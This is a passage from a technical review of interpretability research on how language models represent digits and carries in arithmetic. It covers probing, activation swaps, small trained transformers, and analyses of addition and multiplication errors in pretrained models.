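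### Pushing a digit across the boundary

If the noise account is right, a small change to the hidden state should reverse a close decision, and reversing a clear decision should take a larger change. Wen and colleagues tested this on the strand for column sums ending in 3, where a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives the digit 5. They calculated the direction from the average state for 4 to the average state for 5 and pushed individual final-layer hidden states along it. A positive push should raise the carry, and a negative push should lower it.

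| Potential | Correct digit | Digit the model wrote | Push needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The two errors, both very close to a potential of 2, needed smaller pushes than the two correct answers, as the account predicts. But these are only four examples, and the test is easy to pass. In the final layer, any direction from the average 4 to the average 5 should raise the score of the token 5 relative to that of 4, and a smaller push reverses their order when the scores are close. The result shows that neighboring digits had similar scores in the errors, but it doesn't establish that the direction represents a carry. A harder test would apply the same direction to a state with a column sum of 6 and check whether it turns a 7 into an 8.

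### Whether the carry or the column sum is at fault

A digit can be wrong because of a bad carry or because the model has added up the column incorrectly. Wen and colleagues compared the two using a method for correcting errors, which recomputes each digit from one probe for the column sum and another for the carry potential. They replaced one probe's reading at a time with the true value:

| Column sum | Carry | Digits correct |
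|---|---|---|
| From the probe | From the probe | 86.7% |
| From the probe | True value | 96.0% |
| True value | From the probe | 90.5% |

Supplying the true carry helped more than supplying the true column sum, so the paper concludes that the noisy carry is the main cause of errors.

The experiment is less direct than it looks, because in this version of the method the final digit always comes from adding the two inputs. The 96.0% is therefore just the accuracy of the column-sum probe, and the 90.5% is the accuracy of the potential probe. Their product is 86.9%, almost exactly the result with both probes.

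In the comparison, the column sum is easier than the carry to read from the hidden state, which fits the noise account. But part of the gap may come from the choice of probe. At the fifth digit, a probe trained on the carry itself read it more accurately (96.84%) than the potential probe (92.08%).

### Where the two accounts differ

For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the potential is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. The tens digits add up to 9 and the potential is close to a whole number, so both accounts predict that a carry error is more likely. Their predictions differ for other sums. The table gives the predicted chance of a wrong carry into the hundreds at a noise level of 0.05.

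| Sum | Tens column | Potential | One-column lookahead | Noisy potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 + 250 = 390 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 147 + 252 = 399 | 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 149 + 249 = 398 | 8 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |
| 151 + 250 = 401 | 10 | 1.01 | 0% | 42% |

If the lookahead account is right, the units should make no difference when the tens add up to 9, and no other tens sum should cause errors. If the noise account is right, the units always have a small effect, and tens that add up to 8 or 10 can also cause errors.

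The results from the five sets of 100 sums favor the noise account. For random sums in which the tens add up to 9, noise of 0.05 predicts 68% accuracy when the units produce a carry and 76% when they don't. Gemma 2 2B scored 68% and 75%. This match is closer than one should expect, because the noise level comes from a different model adding longer numbers. More importantly, the two predicted accuracies add up to well over 100%, as the models' actual accuracies do. This would be impossible under the strict lookahead rule.

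Mistral and Gemma 2 9B, however, did better when there was a carry than when there was none, which is the opposite of what unbiased noise would produce. One explanation, suggested alongside the lookahead account, is that Gemma 2 9B tends to add a carry in uncertain cases. The noise account could also explain the result if some models estimate the potential slightly too high.

Neither account explains how a model handles a carry inside a multi-digit token. Llama 3 8B got at least 99% of hundreds digits right in all five sets, even though it had to work out the whole chain of carries at once. Wen and colleagues studied only models with single-digit tokens. They expect other models to have a similar structure, but with the carry signals mixed into the representations of whole tokens.

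Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested much larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and to write just the answer. For each wrong answer, they looked at the leftmost wrong digit and at the total of the column to its right, including any carry into that column. The most common carrying errors by far were a digit one too high next to a total of 9 and a digit one too low next to a total of 10. These made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers.

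These carry errors were largely consistent with each close decision having the same chance of failure, independent of the others. Independent noise at each digit would produce this pattern, as would an independent guess.

Columns that total 10 could help separate the two accounts. A column can reach 10 because its digits add up to 9 and it receives a carry, or because its digits add up to 10 without one. The lookahead rule predicts errors only when the digits add up to 9, while the noise account predicts them in both cases, because the potential lies between 1.0 and 1.1 either way. Bie and colleagues count the two cases together, but anyone with the models' answers could count them separately without looking inside the models.

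## Carries in small models trained from scratch

The components that handle carries are hard to isolate in a large language model because they share the network with everything else the model has learned. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers on arithmetic alone, where the researchers can choose training problems that can't be solved without handling carries.

### Chains of nines in addition

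The first detailed account of such a network is now mostly of historical interest. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a single-layer network to add five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. It writes the highest digit first. For each digit of the answer, its three attention heads look at three neighboring columns. To write the thousands digit, they collect the following:

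- From the thousands: the last digit of the column sum, so 8 + 7 gives 5
- From the hundreds: whether the column produces a carry, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither
- From the tens: whether the column produces a carry

These results can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP memorizes the right digit for each combination, but they did not test this. The network looks two columns ahead, one more than in the lookahead rule for pretrained models. It can add 45 + 55, but it is unreliable on 445 + 555 = 1000, where a carry from the units must pass through two columns that each add up to 9.

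In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) removed this limit. They trained 46 networks, mostly with two or three layers, and filled 60% of the training data with the kinds of problems that earlier networks had failed. Twenty-nine of the networks made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems.

The accurate networks put each column into one of three classes: it produces a carry, it does not, or it adds up to 9 and is uncertain. An uncertain column takes its value from the column to its right. In 555 + 448 = 1003, this works as follows:

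1. The hundreds add up to 9, so their carry is uncertain.
2. The tens also add up to 9, so the hundreds remain uncertain.
3. The units add up to 13 and produce a carry. The tens and hundreds therefore produce one too, and the answer begins with 1.

No carry reaches the units column, so it is never uncertain, and every chain ends there or earlier. A model that followed the one-column lookahead rule would stop after the first step and guess.

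Quirke and colleagues found the components for these steps in all 27 accurate networks that could add. In four of the networks, they also swapped activations to change only the carry that decides a chain, and only the answer digit that depends on that carry changed. In a five-digit network, they kept 48 of the 152 components and replaced the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random components instead. When they kept the original 48 and replaced the rest with activations from other problems, it retained 62%, so the description is good but incomplete.

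*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two networks that learned two-digit addition. It reports that the one trained to use few attention connections looked up the carry only when the sum required one. The ordinary network gave the same answers, but its attention was spread over many tokens, which made its method much harder to follow.

### Why multiplication is harder to learn

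In multiplication, a column can contain several products, and the carries can be larger than 1. For 47 × 86, the columns are as follows:

1. Units: 7 × 6 = 42. Write 2 and carry 4.
2. Tens: 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80, and the carry makes 84. Write 4 and carry 8.
3. Hundreds: 4 × 8 = 32, and the carry makes 40. Write 0 and carry 4.
4. Thousands: only the carry remains. Write 4, which gives 4042.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, focus on the total in each column after adding the incoming carry, here 42, 84, 40 and 4. If *s*<sub>k</sub> is the sum of the products in column *k* and *r*<sub>k−1</sub> is the incoming carry, this running sum is

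*ĉ*<sub>k</sub> = *s*<sub>k</sub> + *r*<sub>k−1</sub>

As in addition, this total determines both the digit and the outgoing carry, so later columns need nothing else from the earlier ones. Without it, a network would have to work out each later digit from the individual products. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, ten of these products affect the thousands digit.

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers, with all numbers written units first. With ordinary training, using only the problems and their answers, the network got about 81% of the digits right but only 1% of the complete answers. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third lowest, but never the four in between. A network with 12 layers did no better.

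They conclude that training gets stuck in a local optimum, a state that no small change improves. This may be partly because a partial column sum gives very little information about the last digit of the full sum. In the tens column of 47 × 86, a network that computes 4 × 6 = 24 but not 7 × 8 still can't predict that the total ends in 4. Learning one product therefore hardly improves the network's predictions until it has learned the others.

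The same two-layer network reached 100% with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included written intermediate steps. Each pass through the data removed eight more tokens of these steps, until only the problem and the answer remained.

In the trained network, each first-layer attention head combines a digit from one number with a digit from the other and stores the result at an earlier token. The second layer then collects the pairs required for the current digit. Each stored result is a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit. This sum identifies the pair, so a later step can compute the product.

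A linear probe could read the running sum much more accurately from this network than from the one that had failed. To check that the running sum was what the failed network lacked, Bai and colleagues returned to ordinary training and added a second objective that trained the network to make the running sum readable from two attention heads. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps.

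Ordinary training sometimes succeeds. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, got a tiny transformer to multiply five-digit numbers with more than 99.9% accuracy. For multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit, writing the answer starting with the units digit raised the accuracy of a model with three attention heads from 89.8% to 99.3%, because the model could use the digits it had already written. These networks learned chained carries last.

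Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the difficulty comes from the layout and the type of network, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranged the products of binary digits on a grid so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells. A 321-parameter network that repeatedly applies one local rule was trained on numbers with up to 6 binary digits and then multiplied 4,096-digit binary numbers without error. Transformers learned the single steps perfectly on the same grid but failed when they had to repeat them.

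Wei's network had less to learn than Bai and colleagues' because training provided the correct result of each step. Each cell also held a value showing whether its number was odd or even, which gives the remainder needed for a binary digit.

### Digits on a pentagonal prism

Bai and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the final hidden states of the network that had learned to multiply. The ten digits lay at the corners of a pentagonal prism, a solid with two parallel pentagons as its ends. The hidden states of the network that had failed showed no obvious pattern.

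The prism combines two remainders. The remainder *n* mod 2 determines which pentagon a digit is on, and *n* mod 5 determines its corner:

| Angle | *n* mod 5 | Even pentagon | Odd pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 72° | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 144° | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 216° | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 288° | 4 | 4 | 9 |

Parity and the remainder after division by 5 can be added separately. In 7 + 8, an odd and an even number give an odd one, and the remainders 2 and 3 add up to 5, which leaves a remainder of 0. The only odd digit with remainder 0 is 5, the last digit of 15. Fu and colleagues used the same split into factors of 2 and 5 to explain their results for networks trained on sums in different bases.

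The prism shows only the three strongest directions. The network also has a wave of period 10, which is an ordinary digit circle. A constant and waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 explained a median of 99% of the variation across digits in the final hidden states and 84% in the embeddings. The 84% is less impressive than it looks, because these waves cover five of the nine independent ways in which ten values can vary and would explain about 56% of the variation in random values.

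*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) had already found a related shape in a small network for three-digit addition. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, shared a corner of a pentagon, and a carry turned the pentagon by one corner. Another direction separated digits 0–4 from digits 5–9.

### A space between digits

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, got a network to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, an extra objective or reversed digits. The network has six layers and 4.8 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained it on a million problems, chosen so that it often met problems with many carries. The important change was to put a space token between the digits. With zeros added in front to give every number a fixed length, 47 × 86 = 4042 becomes:

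0 0 4 7 * 0 0 8 6 = 0 0 0 0 4 0 4 2

With the spaces, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% of the answers exactly right. Without them, the network got 1%.

Without spaces, the network has to use the hidden state at each digit both to represent that digit and to compute the next one. A space has no digit to represent, so the network can use the whole hidden state there to compute the next digit. Satariyan and colleagues think this is probably the reason for the improvement. But the spaces also give the network more positions to compute in and may help it line up the columns, and the researchers have not yet separated these effects.

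They trained the version without spaces only once. The gap is large, and Bai and colleagues also got about 1% from ordinary training without spaces, so bad luck probably isn't the explanation. Still, one run isn't enough to tell how often the format fails. In that run, the network never learned the middle digits, even with twice as many training steps.

With spaces, the network learned the outermost digits of the result first and the middle digits last. The lowest digit depends only on the product of the two numbers' last digits. The highest digit depends in principle on every digit of both numbers, but the approximate size of the result is usually enough to determine it.

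The embeddings of the digits 0 to 9 lie on a circle in order of value, with the space token near the center. For each column of the answer, the hidden states at the space before the digit also form a ring. After layer 3 (counting from 0), the angle on this ring varies with the incoming carry, which goes up to 30 in the data. Problems without carries fill only a short arc, while those with a carry into every possible column fill nearly the whole ring. After the last layer, the hidden states are grouped by the digit the network will output next.

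The carry code may look circular only because of the plotting methods. Satariyan and colleagues used principal component analysis and diffusion maps, which arrange points according to their closest neighbors. Both methods can bend a simple scale from small to large into an arc, so the smallest and largest carries may not be neighbors in the hidden state.

### Swapping the carry

To test whether the network uses the carry at this position, Satariyan and colleagues ran activation swaps between problems with different carries into the thousands column, which they call column 3:

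1. Take a problem with an incoming carry of 10 as the base.
2. Find a source problem with an incoming carry of 5 and the same column sum, or the closest available. The match was exact in at least 90% of cases.
3. Replace the base's hidden state at the space before the thousands digit with the source's.
4. Check whether the digit changes to the one that a carry of 5 would give.

If the column sum is 83, for example, the digit should change from 3 (83 + 10 = 93) to 8 (83 + 5 = 88). This happened in 46% of cases when they made the swap after layer 2, 67% after layer 3 and 84% after layer 4. Before layer 2, no position had an effect above 11%. (A swap after layer 5, the last one, would always transfer the source's answer, so it gives no information about the carry.)

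Matching the column sums was essential. In a test on the next column, swapping in an average over unmatched problems succeeded only about 10% of the time. But matching makes the result ambiguous. Satariyan and colleagues point out that the swapped state might hold the running sum, 88 in this example, instead of the carry alone. It might even hold the finished digit, 8. The swaps after layers 2 and 3 are better evidence for a carry than the more successful swap after layer 4, because the states after layer 3 are still arranged by carry. Using pairs whose column sums end in different digits would distinguish these possibilities.

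The network handles the carry into column 4, the ten-thousands, less directly. It writes the hundred-thousands digit first, and that digit also depends on this carry. The network apparently assembles the carry at the space before the hundred-thousands digit, then copies it to the next space. Swapping the hidden state at the earlier space worked in 36–39% of cases after layers 2 and 3. Swapping it at the space before the ten-thousands digit had no effect through layer 3 and worked only 15% of the time after layer 4. Satariyan and colleagues have not identified the attention heads that do the copying.

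The remaining errors are mostly in the thousands and ten-thousands digits and are almost always off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this, but so would a small shift around the digit circle. The network uses the same embeddings to read and write digits, so neighboring digits also receive similar scores at the output. On the pentagonal prism, by contrast, the nearest corners belong to digits that differ by 4, 5 or 6. One could distinguish carry errors from shifts on the circle by checking whether errors are more common when the lower columns come close to producing another carry.

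### What applies to large pretrained models

Kruthoff looked for the small networks' method in three pretrained models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 sums of four-digit numbers. In Llemma, a model for mathematics, the hidden states first separated columns that add up to 10 or more from the rest. In later layers, they separated digits that need a carry from those that do not, the same order as in the small addition networks. Disabling two attention heads lowered Llemma's accuracy from 87% to 30%, and disabling a pair in the chat model Zephyr lowered it from 85% to about 34%.

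Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive. The two heads move digits to the position where the model writes the answer, so disabling them would damage almost any method of addition. Kruthoff also disabled the final MLP in the small networks. Columns without a carry stayed mostly correct, but most digits that needed a carry were too low by 1. This is much more specific evidence of a carry mechanism, and there is no equivalent test for the pretrained models.

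Researchers have found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in many pretrained models, so the periodic parts of the digit code appear there too, but the exact procedure for chains of nines may not. Quirke and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they note that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead combines a rough sum with an exact units digit. Long chains of carries are rare in the text pretrained models learn from, so training puts much less pressure on them to develop a procedure that handles every case.

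Nobody has yet looked for the carry ring in a pretrained model. Satariyan and colleagues see no conflict between their results and the simple rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, because pretrained models did not learn arithmetic in a format that reserves a position for each carry. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training a large model on spaced digits.

Extra tokens can help a large model even without such training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler tokens improved Claude Opus 4.5's arithmetic when it answered without written reasoning, whether or not the prompt explained their purpose. This supports the idea that extra positions are useful in themselves, though it doesn't show what the model computes there. In the same tests, most models solved over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning,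 but frontier models still couldn't solve five-digit ones in July 2026.

Large models may also multiply differently from small ones. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares how well the openings of different written solutions fit a model's predictions. Openings that split a number into parts, as in 47 × 80 + 47 × 6, fit better than those that worked column by column. The comparison covers only written solutions, so a model might still use columns when it answers at once. But researchers looking for carries in a large model should not assume that it multiplies like a small network trained only on multiplication.

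## Which arithmetic errors the digit structure explains

Levy and Geva started looking for separately stored digits because Llama 3 8B's wrong answers to sums often differ from the right ones by exactly 10 or 100. Misreading a digit could cause these errors, but a wrong carry could too, so the errors alone do not show that the model stores digits separately.

### Wrong sums and wrong comparisons

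Levy and Geva gave the model 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total between 0 and 1,000. Most errors were multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and often it was not the units digit.

GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. It rarely failed on short sums, so Levy and Geva gave it 15 numbers to add (the main text of their paper says 20). Most of its errors were multiples of 10. When they used longer numbers instead of more numbers, errors that were multiples of 100 and 1,000 also appeared.

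They also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differ in a single digit, such as 121 and 171.

| Digit that differs | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4,232 | 259 | 94% |
| Tens | 4,351 | 140 | 97% |
| Hundreds | 4,054 | 356 | 92% |

Noise in a single stored magnitude would not explain either result. In the sums, the wrong answers would follow a bell curve around the right one, so an error of 1 would be more common than an error of 10. In the comparisons, the model would make the most errors on numbers that are close together. Noise strong enough to cause 6% errors in the units pairs would almost never reverse two numbers 10 or more apart. If the noise were strong enough to cause 8% errors in the hundreds pairs, the model would do little better than chance on the units pairs.

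The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an error of 1 also changes only one digit nine times out of ten, as when 833 becomes 834. The wrong digit was often the tens or hundreds digit, which is stronger evidence against a single magnitude.

The comparisons are useful because they involve no carries. But randomly misreading digits wouldn't produce exactly these results either. With 371 and 375, misreading the 3 or the 7 in one of the numbers could also reverse the order. With 375 and 975, misreading a tens or units digit wouldn't change the order. Misreading should therefore cause the most errors in the units pairs and the fewest in the hundreds pairs, but the hundreds pairs had the most. Some errors may have nothing to do with how the model stores numbers. For example, a habit of choosing the second number would affect all three kinds of pair equally. Asking each question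 in both orders would reveal it.

### Misread digits, carry slips and value errors

Levy and Geva illustrate their argument with 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833. They say that a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. These wrong answers don't all point to the same cause:

- **633** fits a misread digit, such as 324 read as 124. A lost carry can't explain it. The tens column passes a 1 to the hundreds, and losing that 1 would give 733.
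- **823** fits a misread tens digit, but also a carry slip, meaning a carry that is one too high or too low. The units add up to 23, so they should pass a 2 to the tens. If the model passes a 1 instead, it gets 823.
- **834** fits a small error in the value of the sum. It also fits a units digit misread by one, but not a carry slip, because no carry reaches the units.

The table shows the error sizes that each cause would produce in sums of this kind.

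| Cause | Size of the error | Wrong answers for 833 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the value of the sum | Usually 1 or 2 | 832, 834, 831 |
| One misread digit in an operand | 1 to 9 units, tens or hundreds | 834, 823, 633 |
| One carry slip | Exactly 10 or 100 | 823, 843, 733, 933 |
| Rough sum with an exact units digit | Usually 10 | 823, 843 |
| One operand shifted by a place | Usually large | 2021 (132 read as 1320) |

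An error of exactly 10 therefore has at least three possible causes. The share of errors in the units digit is more informative. If the model misread digits equally often in all three places, about a third of its errors would be in the units digit, whereas carrying mistakes would not change that digit.

Carry errors should be common in sums of seven numbers, where the carry from the units can be anything from 0 to 6, compared with 0 or 1 when adding two numbers. Using a noise model of carries, Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's estimate of the carry became less precise as it added more numbers. At the noise level they measured for five numbers, about a fifth of all carries would be wrong, so a sum with two carries would fail more than a third of the time even if the model read every digit correctly. This is only a rough guide to Llama 3 8B, which gets about half of its sums of seven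 two-digit numbers wrong, because it may handle carries differently.

Two-digit operands have no hundreds digit to misread, so when their sum is off by exactly 100, the error must come from a carry or from the way the model produces the answer.

The clearest way to separate misread digits from carry slips is to sort the answers that are off by 10 by the sum of their units column. If carry slips are responsible, answers that are 10 too high should be most common when the units add up to just under a multiple of ten, such as 29. Answers that are 10 too low should be most common when the units add up to a multiple of ten or slightly more, such as 30 or 31. Errors from a misread tens digit should not depend on the units. Llama 3 8B gets about half of its answers wrong, so a few thousand sums would be enough for this test.

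Wen and colleagues' results suggest that Qwen3-4B makes carry slips, because its off-by-one errors clustered where the lower columns came close to producing another carry. Misreading a digit as its neighbor would also give off-by-one errors, but those would not depend on the lower columns. At the fifth digit of the answer, 657 of 705 errors were off by one, so at most 48 resemble 633, where a digit is wrong by two or more. When a probe could no longer recover the right column sum from the hidden state, the errors were scattered and did not follow the carry pattern. A minority of errors therefore seem to have another cause, which could include misread digits.

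A similar confusion arises in small networks trained only on addition. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) examines models that learned to add two-digit numbers and then had to add three-digit ones. Some errors that looked like plain mistakes in the tens digit depended systematically on the carry.

### Errors of 10 and 100 without a tens digit

A model can make errors of exactly 10 even if it has no separate code for the tens digit. Zhou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add two numbers up to 260 and read its preferred answer after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. Other parts of the calculation then selected the number with the right remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

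Their example is 15 + 93 = 108. If the remainders are right but the rough sum is too low or too high, the best match could be 98 or 118. Both answers are off by exactly 10, though the model has misread no digit and lost no carry. The same could happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also combined a rough sum with an exact units digit. Errors of exactly 100 are harder to explain this way, because the model would need an exact code for the last two digits, such as a wave of period 100, and a rough sum that was wrong by about 50 or more.

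Errors of 10 and 100 also occur in counting, where there are no columns to add. In Dai and Fan's counting test, Gemini 3.7 Flash was accurate up to a few hundred identical items. Beyond that, 32 of its 47 errors were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit was still right in 49 of 56 answers. Gemma 4 26B became inaccurate at much smaller counts, and its most common wrong answer was exactly 10 too low.

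Dai and Fan checked whether the missing hundred came from writing the final number. They asked Gemini 3.7 Flash for the count in English words, and then as digits separated by spaces. Among the wrong answers, 31 of 62 in words and 42 of 58 in spaced digits were exactly 100 too low, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 items, so the format of the answer was not the cause. But the model wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before each answer and may have skipped a hundred there.

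These results support the idea that a model can get the hundreds wrong and the rest of the number right. Representing each digit separately would allow this, but so would a wave of period 100 combined with an imprecise representation of overall size. The prompts contained no numbers to misread, so a round error doesn't have to start with a misread operand.

### Whether 9 and 0 are neighbors

On a digit circle, 9 is next to 0, so a small error should turn a 9 into a 0 as easily as a 4 into a 5. If the tens digit of 893 moves one step too far around the circle, the answer becomes 803, which is off by 90. If the carry into the tens place is one too high, the answer is 903 instead, because the hundreds digit also goes up by one.

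There are 20 one-step slips, two for each digit, and two of them cross between 9 and 0. If all digits are equally common, a tenth of the one-step slips in the tens place of the answer should change it by 90 and the rest by 10. A slip in an operand would have the same effect, so reading 139 as 130 would make the sum 9 too low. Errors of 9, 90 and 900 are a good test of the circle because no other cause in the table makes them especially likely.

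Wen and colleagues argue that slips between 9 and 0 are rare. They cite the open curve of digits in the final layer of Qwen3-4B, where 0 and 9 are far apart, and a similar line of digits in Qwen3-8B. They suggest that a small disturbance can't turn one into the other at that distance.

The paper defines an off-by-one error modulo 10, so a 9 in place of a 0 would count as one. The 657 off-by-one errors it reports could therefore include some errors like this, but the reported results do not show whether they do.

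Writing the digits from left to right could also make it rare for the model to write a 9 in place of a 0. In 147 + 253 = 400, the tens digits add up to 9 and receive a carry from the units. If the model misses this carry, its first mistake is writing 3 in the hundreds place. If it writes 4, it has already allowed for the carry, and a 9 in the tens place would contradict this. Wen and colleagues stopped each answer at the first wrong digit, so they would seldom see a 9 in place of a 0, whatever the arrangement of the digits.

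Both arrangements may also be real. Levy and Geva saw circles in layers 2 and 5, at the position of the number itself. Wen and colleagues studied the last layer, where the model is about to choose among ten output tokens. A circle in the early layers could become an open curve in later ones. A better test would use sums without carries and check how often the model misreads a 9 in an operand as a 0.

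### Multiplication errors that skip the neighboring digits

Some multiplication errors do not fit a ten-point circle. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, from single digits up to three-digit by four-digit numbers. The models had to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong in 3,542 answers, and in 92.7% of these the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one. A random wrong digit would match about 44% of the time.

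Neighbors on the digit circle always have opposite parity, so at most 7.3% of these errors could be slips to a neighboring digit. The same limit applies to carries that are off by one. The effect was much weaker or absent in the other models.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
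| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. For example, on the pentagonal prism that Bai and colleagues found in a small multiplication network, an error that moved from one corner to another of the same pentagon would change the digit but not its parity.

These errors could also come from a wave that encodes the whole product. If the units digit is right and the tens digit has the right parity, the product has the right remainder after division by 20. A model with an accurate wave of period 20 and a rough estimate of the product's size would make this kind of error. Feucht and colleagues found a clear wave of period 20 in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. With the wave, the most common error should be exactly 20, which usually changes the tens digit by 2. The prism instead predicts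 that the tens digit will most often be off by 4 or 6, because the nearest digits of the same parity differ by those amounts.

Errors in the highest places looked more like those in addition. In Qwen3.5-2B, 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands place and 85% in the hundred-thousands place were off by one. Carry slips could cause this, but so could a slightly inaccurate estimate of the product's size. On products of two-digit numbers, the noise formula for carries fitted the model's error rates worse than a flat line did. So no single digit code explains the errors in every place, even in the model with the strongest parity effect.

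### Misaligned numbers and borderline carries

The largest analysis of addition errors in commercial models is by Bie and colleagues (February 2026). They tested models from 2024 and 2025, giving each one 100 random sums for every length up to 100 digits, or 10,000 in all. Without code, all the models became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

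One of the two kinds of mistake Bie and colleagues looked for was misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting 555555 one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. They counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 tries.

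The other kind is an error at a borderline carry: the column to the right totals 9 and the model adds a carry, or it totals 10 and the model leaves one out. Together, the two kinds account for most of the errors in every model:

| Model | Errors explained |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

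This limits how many of the errors misread digits could explain. A digit misread by one could look like a borderline carry error if it happened to be next to the right total, but with random digits this would occur only about 10% of the time, so most misread digits would be among the unexplained errors. On this estimate, misread digits could account for at most 13% of the errors in Claude Opus 4.1, 8% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 41% in GPT-5, whose unexplained errors could have many other causes.

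Misalignment is still evidence of how models store numbers. We would not expect a model that added two magnitudes to produce the first six digits of a shifted sum, so the model must handle a number in parts and match each part to a place. But these parts may be tokens rather than digits. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, whose tokens hold up to three digits, most often shifted a number by three places, the width of a full token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use single-digit tokens, usually shifted a number by one place.

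Token boundaries also affected how often models misaligned numbers. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that every token was full. In GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, the misalignment rate also rose and fell every three digits. The models with single-digit tokens didn't show this pattern, but they misaligned numbers more often overall, so longer tokens may help with alignment if they are all the same length.

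Borderline carries followed a simple statistical rule. If a model fails at each one with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting through a sum with *n* of them is

P(correct) = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 2%, for instance, a model would get through 15 borderline carries about 74% of the time. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many borderline carries each model handled correctly before its first failure. The counts were close to the rule's predictions, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models failed at the last borderline carry less often than predicted, which fits their generally higher accuracy in the lowest places.

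The independence suggests that a model computes each carry locally, with no running error that makes all later digits unreliable. Column-by-column addition would behave this way. The independence does not show whether the columns hold digit circles or some other code, because the rule depends only on the carry decisions.

The number of carries doesn't reliably predict how hard a sum is. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares carry patterns in three versions of a model, pooling answers given with and without written working. The models got 96.8% to 100% of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits looked likely to produce a long chain of carries but didn't. A regular chain may be easy to recognize, and the paper notes that some long-chain problems are easier than more varied sums with shorter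 chains.

### What changes with written working and tools

Current models make far fewer of these mistakes when they can reason in writing. On October 31, 2026, Mohsenvand tested ten language models on sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems for each length (*Sketchpad*, 2026). The models in the table used high reasoning settings and had up to 32,768 tokens for their reasoning and answer.

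| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | All products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20/20 | 18/20 | 19/20 | 120/120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20/20 | 19/20 | 17/20 | 120/120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20/20 | 18/20 | 9/20 | 120/120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19/20 | 18/20 | 2/20 | 120/120 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17/20 | 6/20 | 0/20 | 93/120 |

The first three models also got every shorter sum right, so they made no errors in the range where the 2025 models had struggled. This improvement can't all be due to written working, because the models are newer as well. Written working doesn't always help, either. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the 220 problems without it and only 3 with it, because it ran out of tokens on all the others.

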